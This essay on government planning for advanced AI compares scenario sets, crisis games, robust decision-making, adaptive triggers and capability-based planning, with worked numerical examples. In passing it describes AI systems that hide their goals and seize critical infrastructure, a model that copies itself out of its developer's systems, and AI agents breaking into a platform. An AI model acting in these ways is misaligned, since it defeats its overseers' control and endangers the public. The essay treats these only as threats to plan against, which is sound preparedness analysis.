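| Slows | Slow Burn | Organisations give AI limited autonomy, growth and job losses are small, and defences contain most harm |
| Slows | Open Frontier | Open-weight models come close to the best ones, many countries compete, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Continues | Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved, the economy booms and allies agree on safety standards |
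| Continues | Transformation Economy | AI is about as capable, but firms replace many workers and most profits go abroad |
| Takes off | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks, conceals its goals and gains control of critical systems |

Scenarios can add to a forecast of when AGI will arrive by showing how security and employment could differ at similar levels of AI capability. In the table, Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. AI can do similar work in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but unemployment reaches recession levels only in Transformation Economy. A minister with a perfect forecast of AI's abilities might therefore still not know whether to prepare for a boom or a jobs crisis.

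The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. The scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the office expects the real future to combine elements of several or to move from one to another. Anyone who wanted to assign probabilities would therefore first have to redefine the scenarios so that exactly one could come true.

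Even the fastest scenario, Take-Off, may be too slow. In it, AI surpasses experts from 2029, whereas Lifland and colleagues thought in November 2026 that AI would probably automate AI research during 2027. Automating AI research is a narrower milestone than surpassing experts, but a safety policy that takes until the end of 2028 to set up could pass the test in all five scenarios and still arrive too late in a future that some forecasters consider likely.

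The office recommends using the scenarios in three exercises. In backcasting, a department describes the future it wants in 2030 and works backwards to find the steps needed. In stress testing, it tests a proposed policy against all five scenarios and notes where the policy fails, who gains or loses, and what to change now. In the third, officials imagine a shock, such as a trend stopping or a trusted policy failing, perhaps because nobody can test a general-purpose system across all its uses. The shock could also be something they had ruled out, such as worldwide agreement on safety standards.

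The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios to hospitals and care homes. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the country would use advanced AI rather than whether it would exist. It kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry about them.

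Leaving out the slow futures simplifies the exercise, but the department learns less from it. If the invented government removed its slow future, Build would beat Wait by 75 to 60 in the steady future and by 40 to 0 in the fast one. The government could then reject Wait without assigning any probabilities, but only because it had left out the one future in which waiting is best. Similarly, a health service that tests an expensive AI programme only in futures with excellent AI will not find out how much it would lose if AI disappoints.

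Adapting the scenarios to one field helps keep out irrelevant information, which is a common reason why scenarios have no effect. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research on scenarios, finds that even well-made ones can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people or have no firm place in the organisation.

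### Eight worlds for American strategy

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems in the US government, use a simpler scheme in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026). They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the best systems. They keep all eight worlds that result from combining two possible answers to each question.

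| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider an emergency national programme, impose the strictest export controls, seek mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Use its lead to slow down for safety and share access with allies |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively, strengthen defences, keep AI from rogue states and terrorists |
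| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a short lead to strengthen defences and safeguards |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research for the long term and spread American systems early |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the economic gains |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Compete mainly to get American systems adopted abroad |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default worldwide |

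The grid helps explain why people disagree about export controls on chips. In World 1, the United States would tighten them as far as it could enforce them. In World 7, they would bring less benefit and in extreme cases could hurt American firms competing for foreign customers. Two officials who agree about what the controls do may therefore still disagree about whether to have them, because each has a different world in mind. Other measures, such as securing enough computing power and electricity and working closely with allies, are useful in most of the eight worlds.

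Sullivan and Feldman use probabilities, which the British office avoids. They want policymakers to choose the world they think most likely as a base case and test each policy against it. Policymakers would then protect the country against the worst worlds, even unlikely ones, and check which policies they could reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of change and update the odds, and the government would keep a plan ready for every world.

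The protection matters because even a well-chosen base case will probably be wrong. If a planner is 60% confident in each of her three answers, and the answers are independent, her base case has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The answers are unlikely to be independent, since Sullivan and Feldman expect China would start racing almost at once if the United States reached superintelligence. She would therefore need to estimate the probability of each combination directly instead of multiplying.

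Their scheme also has no axis for whether people can control superintelligence. They discuss loss of control as a danger within several worlds, and suggest distinguishing beneficial from dangerous superintelligence if superintelligence comes within reach. Yudkowsky and Soares would make this distinction first, because an American lead would not help if the leading system killed everyone. The British scenarios score security separately, but only Take-Off combines very capable AI with a loss of control. Neither set includes a future in which AI progresses at its current pace and proves hard to control.

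### RAND's crisis games

In a crisis game, people respond to a scenario under time pressure. RAND runs its AI games on a platform called Infinite Potential. One RAND report covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios that include a surprise cyberattack and an energy crisis on the Korean peninsula. Another covers 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. Some games may appear in both reports. In every game, AI advances faster than governments can manage it, and the players have to devise both an immediate and a longer-term response.

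*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) describes seven more games, each two hours long. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, China spreads messages that exploit Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, and the campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

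The players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and could not identify who was responsible in time for it to be useful. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. State and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. Arnold and colleagues recommend prepared response plans, faster ways to identify attackers and share information, arrangements made with AI companies before a crisis, and joint procedures with allies.

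These results show what the players thought was missing, but not whether the recommended measures would work, because RAND didn't compare teams that had them with teams that didn't. The players also concluded that the hostile messages succeeded because many Americans already distrusted the government and AI companies, but a game among officials and academics cannot measure how the public would react. RAND could get stronger evidence by giving half the teams a prepared response plan and comparing how quickly each half reaches a sound decision, although that would show only what works in a game.

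Games are more reliable at revealing gaps that somebody can check afterwards. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) cites Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack that exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal officials. A health ministry can count its beds without believing that a smallpox attack is likely. Similarly, a government can find out whether its states know whom to call if somebody attacks a data centre.

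### Why a detailed story seems likely

People who think a war with China over Taiwan is more likely than a war with China from any cause are committing the conjunction fallacy. A detailed scenario invites the same error. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because A and B cannot both happen more often than A happens. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the fallacy even among professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked some forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break, and this second group gave the higher probabilities, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

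The British Take-Off scenario contains many such details. Five of them are that AI surpasses experts by 2029, American companies merge into a partnership with the government, China is close behind, AI systems hide their goals, and those systems control critical infrastructure. If each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 8%. A reader may feel that the whole story is more likely than that, because each step makes the next seem natural. Readers of *AI 2027*, which tells a single story in great detail, may make the same mistake.

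Planners can keep the story and still avoid the error by asking which details matter to the plan. An emergency shutdown procedure is useful whenever an AI system escapes control, whether or not American companies have merged. The government should therefore estimate the chance of any serious loss of control, which is higher than the chance of the specific one in the story.

Montgomery and Nelson warn that people often fixate on one scenario even when they have several, which narrows their thinking. They add that a frightening scenario can make people ignore probability and treat a possible outcome as a probable one. Montgomery and Nelson therefore expect stories of AI catastrophe to crowd out less dramatic ones. They still think it is better to consider several fictional futures deliberately than to let familiar ones shape a plan unnoticed.

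### How the choice of scenarios biases a plan

Whoever selects the scenarios strongly influences the plan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios to guide emergency preparations. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. An agency that prepared equally for each scenario would have devoted four-fifths of its effort to terrorism, although nobody had shown that terrorism accounted for that share of the danger.

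Montgomery and Nelson cite an older example from Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Kanwisher argued that planning for this case led governments to keep nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. A government whose AI plans covered only a sudden loss of control could make a similar mistake by building an automatic shutdown system that a hacker or a false alarm could set off.

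The invented example shows how the number of scenarios can act as a hidden set of probabilities. If the government gives its three futures equal weight, Build averages about 67 points, while Wait and Brake each average about 53. If an adviser then adds three more versions of the fast, dangerous future, each with the same scores as the original, Brake averages about 57 points across all six scenarios, Build 53 and Wait 27. The government would switch from Build to Brake without having learned anything new about AI.

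Rules for excluding far-fetched scenarios can themselves introduce bias. Montgomery and Nelson advised planners to keep scenarios as close to the present as possible and to avoid any that rely on machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. This advice excludes many far-fetched scenarios, but a planner who applied it strictly in 2020 might also have excluded a swarm of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, which happened less than six years later.

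Without probabilities, a government also cannot use scenarios to decide which weakness to fix first. Suppose it splits the fast future into a huge cyberattack, in which Build scores 70, and a loss of control over AI, in which Build scores only 10. Emergency shutdown equipment would reduce this second weakness, adding 25 points if control were lost, but it would lower the score by 3 points in every future. On expected value, the equipment is worth buying only if the chance of losing control is above 12%. The government could start estimating that chance with Scoblic and Tetlock's clusters of short-range questions.

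### Experiments on scenarios

Two experiments found opposite effects of scenarios on people's confidence in their forecasts. In 1993 Schoemaker had MBA students forecast business matters they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges around their forecasts, a sign that they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their 50-year forecasts of matters such as the world's population than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only the 1996 experiment had a control group, or because the MBA students knew their subject better.

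Meissner and Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning reduced framing bias in students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words, for example as lives saved instead of lives lost. Scenario planning also led the students to rate their own decisions more highly, but that result is less useful because people can be pleased with a bad decision.

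*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) offers the most direct comparison of scenarios with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing an invented fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. One group used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as best-estimate probabilities, and the other used a version that presented it as alternative scenarios. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group significantly more often chose robust strategies, which did well across the whole range of futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

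This is good news for planners who want robust strategies, but it doesn't show that the scenario group would have caught more fish. Montgomery and Nelson warn that if the worst futures are very unlikely, extra attention to them can lead people to give up too much elsewhere. For example, if the fast future had a 1% chance, a government following maximin would lose about 31 points in expectation by choosing Brake over Build.

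Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts instead of students. They ran one-day workshops at a US state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency, each of which wanted advice on investments for the next 30 years. The experts gave their opinions on the investments beforehand. At the state department and the port, the researchers then assigned each expert one scenario, randomizing within each professional group. These experts gave their opinions again after studying that scenario and once more after seeing all the scenarios. At the federal agency, the researchers compared the experts' choices before the exercise with their choices after all the scenarios.

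Seeing all the scenarios did not change the experts' overall confidence. At the port, it averaged 81% both before and after, although nearly 70% of individual judgements had changed. A single scenario tended to shift experts in favour of the investments their group thought useful in it. When they changed their minds about such an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. Experts who had been certain beforehand were much less likely to change their minds.

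The effect of a single scenario is worrying because the experts were judging investments for the real future, and being randomly assigned a scenario is no evidence that it will happen. Some may have had a good reason to change their minds, such as learning of a use for a rail line or port that they had overlooked. But officials who read only Take-Off might come to favour emergency powers just because they had read that scenario instead of Slow Burn, which their colleagues had read. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many minds.

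*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016), a non-randomized study of four companies, found that people tended to rely more on intuition after scenario planning. That could help in a fast-moving crisis, but it could also make a vivid story more persuasive.

The best reason to use several scenarios is that they can lead planners to choose more flexible investments, as happened in the federal agency's workshop. Its 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in 13 types of infrastructure, ranging from paying for specific projects, the least flexible option, to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure without naming the projects. Specific projects made up 65% of their choices before the exercise and still made up 50% afterwards, while the share for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 35%. These figures come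 from few people and one day's work. For the invented government, a similar change would mean funding its AI agency this year but waiting to decide how to split the money between cyber defence and preventing a loss of control.

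## Robust decision-making and adaptive plans

A government that funds an AI agency now and decides later how to split the money has a simple adaptive plan. Robust decision-making is a method for designing such plans and finding where they would fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at RAND around 2000. Like scenario planning, it tests a plan against multiple futures, but with hundreds or thousands of computer simulations instead of a few written stories. The aim is a robust plan, one that does acceptably well in many plausible futures even if it is not the best in any of them.

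Robust decision-making grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a task force to retake them. The ships would take weeks to arrive, and everybody knew what forces each side had, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers refused, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from simulations whose predictions nobody could trust. Supporters of the method think it would have been more useful to ask whether the simulations could help the British decide what forces to send. Even if a model can't predict a battle, an admiral might still use it to learn which fleets do badly under which assumptions.

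### The five steps

In robust decision-making, the analyst starts with a proposed plan and looks for the conditions that would make it fail. People can do this together even if they disagree about how likely each future is, whereas in conventional analysis they first agree on those likelihoods and an analyst then works out the best plan.

1. The people involved frame the decision. They list their aims, the actions they could take and the uncertainties they can't control, and agree on a model that connects these.
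2. Analysts run each candidate plan through the model many times, changing the uncertain assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which each plan fails.
4. They compare what each plan gains and gives up, for example how much more a safer plan costs.
5. Everyone revises the plans, often by adding actions that officials will take only if they see certain signs, and the analysts test the new versions, sometimes against new futures.

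Computers help most in the search for failures. If a plan fails in 4,000 of 20,000 futures, a list of all 4,000 is no use to a minister. Scenario discovery software looks for a short description, such as "demand grows by more than 2% a year and a drought lasts over six years", that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. This gives planners a scenario based on a weakness in their plan, whereas a scenario they write themselves may depend more on what they find vivid. But people still choose the model and the range of assumptions, and the software can't find a danger that the model leaves out.

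### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in the United States. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet a year equally between the states of the upper and lower basins, and a later treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Demand is rising, and nobody knows how much water a warmer climate will leave in the river. In 2010 seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river with them, began a study to plan for the next 50 years, and they used robust decision-making for much of it.

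The analysts combined many patterns of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for dam operation, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flow patterns came from historical and prehistoric records and others from climate models. The Bureau's model then simulated the river and 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. One test of success was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

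Existing management failed in many of these futures. The lower states were in trouble if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Such conditions had occurred before. Under the climate projections, all at least 2°F warmer than the past, the lower states were also in trouble unless rain and snowfall were at least 5% above the historical average.

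The states and other interested groups then put together four packages of measures, such as desalination, reuse of wastewater and conservation on farms. The analysts tested each package as an adaptive plan. In each simulated year, a manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years, and started the next measure on the list if these had dropped below set values. In futures where the water supply declined, the broadest package and one designed for reliability protected Lake Mead best, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package designed with more weight on the environment protected it less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion.

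In 2015 Evan Bloom extended this work by comparing adaptive plans with fixed ones. Keeping the existing system led to large regret in dry futures, as did building everything at once in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, though they still led to too little spending in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was around 30%, all the measures in the study combined would probably not be enough, and the region would need bigger changes such as water markets. This method therefore still uses probabilities, but at the end, to work out what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan to another. The 11% to 58% range in which Build was best in the invented example is the same kind of result.

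The basin's governments have since gone ahead with some of the measures that the planners were least likely to regret. This is decent evidence that the method can help governments with competing interests agree on first steps. It is harder to judge whether the method gave them a better plan, because the study covers the period to 2060 and nobody can observe how the river would have fared under a plan made another way.

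### How much warning would a government get?

A small AI example shows the same steps without a computer. It is illustrative, and the warning level, danger level and response times are made up. Suppose a government watches AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that AI systems complete half the time. It treats a horizon of 16 hours as a warning sign and believes that AI will become dangerous at 160 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. The government's warning time is then

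warning time = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ warning level)

The horizon must grow tenfold, which takes 3.32 doublings. Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and the tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), the METR researchers who introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they thought growth might have sped up in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. METR (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024.

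| Doubling time | Warning time |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 23.3 months |
| 4 months | 13.3 months |
| 89 days | 9.7 months |

If the government needs 12 months to pass a law, hire staff and secure data centres, its plan works at the two slower rates and fails at the fastest. Dividing 12 by 3.32 shows that the plan fails whenever the doubling time is below about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Calculating this threshold doesn't require an estimate of how likely such fast growth is. An official who believes the doubling time is seven months and one who believes it is 89 days can therefore agree on the threshold, even though they disagree about whether the actual doubling time is below it.

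The boundary also shows how little room for error the plan has. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give the government 362 days of warning, about three days too few. On the newer set it is 89 days, which would give 296 days. Changing the test tasks therefore shortened the estimated warning by about two months, with no change in AI.

The next step is to vary the other assumptions. The danger might come when the horizon reaches 80 hours, or 320. The government could also change its plan in two ways. It could start its 12-month response earlier, when the horizon reaches 4 hours ("Early trigger"). Or it could draft the law and train staff now, so that it needs only six months after the 16-hour sign ("Prepared"). The table gives the shortest doubling time, in months, at which each plan still works.

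| Plan | Danger at 80 hours | Danger at 160 hours | Danger at 320 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Early trigger | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Prepared | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

At 89 days, or 2.9 months, the original plan works only if the danger comes at 320 hours, while Prepared and Early trigger work in all three columns. Under Prepared, the government pays for drafting and training even if the horizon never reaches 16 hours. Early trigger costs nothing until the horizon reaches 4 hours, but then the government starts an expensive response that it won't need if progress stalls at 10 hours. If the horizon has already passed 4 hours, Early trigger is no longer an option, and the government has to choose between preparing and relying on slow progress.

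All these figures are based on a constant doubling time. That is doubtful because METR found that AI development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, though it thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). If a four-month doubling time fell to two months, the warning would shrink from 13.3 months to 6.6. The original plan would then fail in every column of the table, and Prepared would fail if the danger came at 80 hours. Even if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes only 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 160 hours after 11.8 months, just too soon for a 12-month response.

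Other evidence suggests that the horizon could mislead in the opposite direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A planner who measured the doubling time during the easier increase could expect AI to reach 160 hours sooner than it will. Naam objects that tests favour tasks with a clear right answer, so AI may reach 16 hours on a test well before it can do 16 hours of ordinary research. The government would then get a longer warning than it expected, but it might also spend a year preparing for something still far away.

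METR has been changing its tests partly for such reasons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A government could therefore track AI performance separately on tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that require judgement. It might begin cheap preparations when the first measure rises and delay costly restrictions until the second does too. This would reduce false alarms, but it would give less warning if AI can do serious damage without good judgement.

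### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Flood planners have worked with this sort of problem for longer. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method closely associated with Dutch flood planning. Planners map sequences of actions, estimate the conditions under which each action will stop being enough, and check which later actions it leaves open. They also choose which indicators to watch, called signposts, and the values at which a prepared action is due, called triggers.

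The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, is a well-known adaptive plan. London relies on walls, embankments and the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that close against tidal surges. The sea might rise by less than a metre this century or by much more. Building immediately for the worst case could waste a lot of money, but waiting until the barrier was inadequate would leave no time to build another. The plan therefore begins with maintaining and raising existing defences, and leaves open several choices for later in the century, including improving the barrier or building a new one. The agency monitors ten indicators, such as sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan about every ten years. After the first full review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

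A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that London will need a new barrier once the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, and that planning and building one takes 20 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the city must start when the rise reaches 40 centimetres, but if it rises by 2 centimetres a year, the city must start at 20 centimetres. Planners therefore have to track the speed of change as well as the level. This is manageable when reviewing the plan every ten years is enough. In the AI example, the path from warning to danger could take less than ten months, and an agency that reviewed its plan once a year might miss all of it.

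The invented government could turn Build into an adaptive plan by adding a trigger for Brake. Suppose monitoring and false alarms lower the plan's score from 85 to 83 in the slow future and from 75 to 72 in the steady one. In the fast, dangerous future, the adaptive plan scores 55 if the warning comes in time for Brake to work and 38 if it doesn't, while plain Build scores 40. If the slow future has a 50% chance, the steady one 30% and the fast one 20%, plain Build has an expected value of 73. The adaptive plan's expected value is 74.1 if the warning is certain to come in time, but 70.7 if it is certain to be late. The trigger is worth adding only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 68%.

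### If-then commitments

AI companies have adopted a version of this design. In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability, such as seriously helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises certain protective steps if one of its models reaches it. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain that such commitments appeal to people who disagree about timelines because they settle who will act and how without requiring anyone to predict when. For example, a company that expects a dangerous model in 2027 could make the same commitment as one that expects it in 2040.

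Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a paper from March, gives the existing policies credit for much of this. Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's High and Critical ratings and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are all triggers. The policies commit the companies to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and they say who decides and what evidence the company must write down. There are two obvious differences from flood planning. The Environment Agency doesn't lose customers when the sea reaches a trigger, whereas a company runs many of the tests that could delay its own product. And each company sets its own levels. Mengesha and colleagues note that these differ a good deal and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. (How well companies have kept these promises is a separate question from whether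 the design is sound.)

Mengesha mainly criticizes the policies for dealing almost entirely with prevention within one company and for one type of hazard. He gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself. No current policy has a clear trigger for that, and it isn't obvious who should do what. The developer might want to investigate quietly, a cloud company might be hosting the copy without knowing it, and a government might hear about it from a newspaper. Each could have a sensible plan that depends on the others doing something they don't intend to do.

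He proposes a public register of plans to close this gap. A government body would publish a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and public agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, at what point, and with what resources. Officials could then look for gaps and conflicts before a crisis. To discourage empty promises, the government might require a company to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the trigger in its plan occurred. Organizations with good plans could get easier access to public contracts or computing power.

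Mengesha supports the case for disclosure with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they don't know the exact threshold for disaster, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate, because each expects too little from the others. Knowing what the others would do might help. But Mengesha also explains that companies would resist because firm triggers reduce their flexibility and badly chosen ones do harm, since false alarms lead people to ignore them and missed alarms let damage build up. Nobody has tried such a register for AI.

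Public bodies could also make if-then rules for the AI they use themselves. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests that certain incidents or new capabilities should automatically trigger independent review, tighter access or suspension, and that agencies should revise the rules every three or six months. The paper offers this as a framework and does not test it.

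### Deciding what a government must be able to do

A trigger is useless if nobody can carry out the action it calls for. Capability-based planning, which defence departments have used for decades, starts from that premise. Planners identify the abilities they would need across a wide range of crises and spend less effort on ranking the crises. Mengesha and colleagues support this approach with the UK's experience of pandemics. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not account for transmission by people without symptoms, which occurred with COVID-19.

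Their August 2026 pilot applies this approach to four classes of AI threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, the team chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three features give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. That should make 32 scenarios, although the paper's discussion of its limits refers to 28. The team then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, raters judged whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored how effective it would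 be and how much harm it might do to others.

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A competent government could usually improvise only one of these 13. Loss of control was the most demanding class. Some of its scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes for any of them, so a government that had prepared most of the list might still fail. Biological attacks and cyberattacks looked more manageable because existing institutions could do part of the work.

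The team then applied several decision rules to the ratings. One counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without doing much harm, another counted those in which nothing could replace it, and another was based only on the worst disasters. Most of the rules gave similar rankings, with mobilising government institutions and taking joint international action near the top. If this holds up, a government could start on these without first deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright. Under that rule, containing a model already in use came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

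The agreement among the other rules is weaker evidence than it seems. They all use the same ratings and require a capability to be at least moderately effective, so they were likely to favour many of the same items. The exception is the rule with a stricter test of effectiveness. A government that wants to coordinate well may still need to spend its money differently from one that wants to stop a dangerous system.

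Mengesha and colleagues treat their particular rankings as tentative, because they did the ratings themselves and many of the ratings are informed guesses about things no government has ever done. A full version would need thousands of expert judgements. Their scenarios all fit at least two of the five futures in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, but are closer to the fastest future than to the slowest. The ratings don't show when to invest in a capability or how much to spend on it. The team recommends two cheap steps that could begin now. Governments could decide which institution will lead in each kind of crisis, and check whether it has working relationships with the AI companies and foreign regulators it would have to call.

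### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

Using simulations to find a plan's weaknesses is fairly uncontroversial. Choosing a plan because it does well enough in most simulations is a decision rule, an alternative to maximizing expected value. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether this rule, which they call robust satisficing, can be justified. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for an option that is good enough.

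The best argument for robust satisficing is that a single best guess can be badly wrong. Suppose three advisers to the invented government put the chance of the fast, dangerous future at 5%, 15% and 50%, all agree on 30% for the steady one, and the evidence doesn't rule out any of their estimates. If the government adopts 5% as its best guess, it will choose Wait, which beats Build by about 3 points on that estimate. But if the chance is 50%, Wait is worse than Build by more than 21 points. It seems unwise to risk that loss for such a small gain. If "good enough" means an expected value of at least 58, all three advisers accept Build, two accept Wait and none accepts Brake, so a government using robust satisficing would choose Build.

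Mogensen and Thorstad think this argument also counts against maximin and the Hurwicz rule when planners apply them to a range of probabilities. Maximin uses only the most pessimistic adviser's view, and the Hurwicz rule uses only the most pessimistic and the most optimistic, whereas robust satisficing takes account of every adviser's view.

But the rule requires somebody to count the advisers, and counting them may bring probabilities back unnoticed. If a plan is better because more of the reasonable probabilities support it, the planner is giving each of them a weight. Leonard Savage, who also proposed minimax regret, pointed out that such weights imply a single probability. If the government gives 5%, 15% and 50% equal weight as candidates for the right answer, then it believes the chance is about 23%, and it could simply use that to calculate expected value.

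Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that Savage's point assumes one of the probabilities is correct and the government doesn't know which. Perhaps none is correct. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact figure, the reasonable attitude may be the whole range from 5% to 50%. The share of the range that supports a plan would then measure support rather than probability. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. Researchers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one.

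The reply fails, or at least is much harder to defend, when planners count futures instead of assigning them probabilities, as they usually do in robust decision-making. Only one future will happen, so a planner who prefers a plan because it works in 80% of the simulated futures seems to be treating them as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad find it difficult to rebut the charge that this implicitly relies on probabilities.

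In the doubling-time example, suppose the planners consider every doubling time from one month to 12, evenly spaced. The original plan works whenever the doubling time is above 3.6 months, which is 76% of the range. Now suppose they describe the same futures by the number of doublings in a year, from one to 12, and space those evenly. The plan works only when there are fewer than 3.32 doublings a year, which is 21% of the range. A plan that was good enough in most futures now fails in most of them, although nothing about AI or the plan has changed. The same thing happened with written scenarios when an adviser added extra versions of the fast future.

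The boundary of 3.6 months doesn't depend on the spacing, so this objection doesn't affect most of Lempert's method. Lempert and his colleagues have written that the method presents the main trade-offs for people to consider and does not determine the best strategy. They also accept expected value where the risks are well understood. A government can safely use the simulations to find out what would make its plan fail, but it needs a further argument before it treats the share of futures in which the plan survives as a reason to adopt it.

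Mogensen and Thorstad use a comparison with voting to explain why a planner should count the cases in which a plan is good enough, rather than those in which it is best. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If the ballot contains two slightly different mixtures, the 60% may split evenly between them, and taxes alone will win with 40%. This can't happen if people vote for every option they find acceptable. Anybody can likewise divide a policy plan into several versions, and counting only the cases in which each version is best would then penalise the plan for having been divided.

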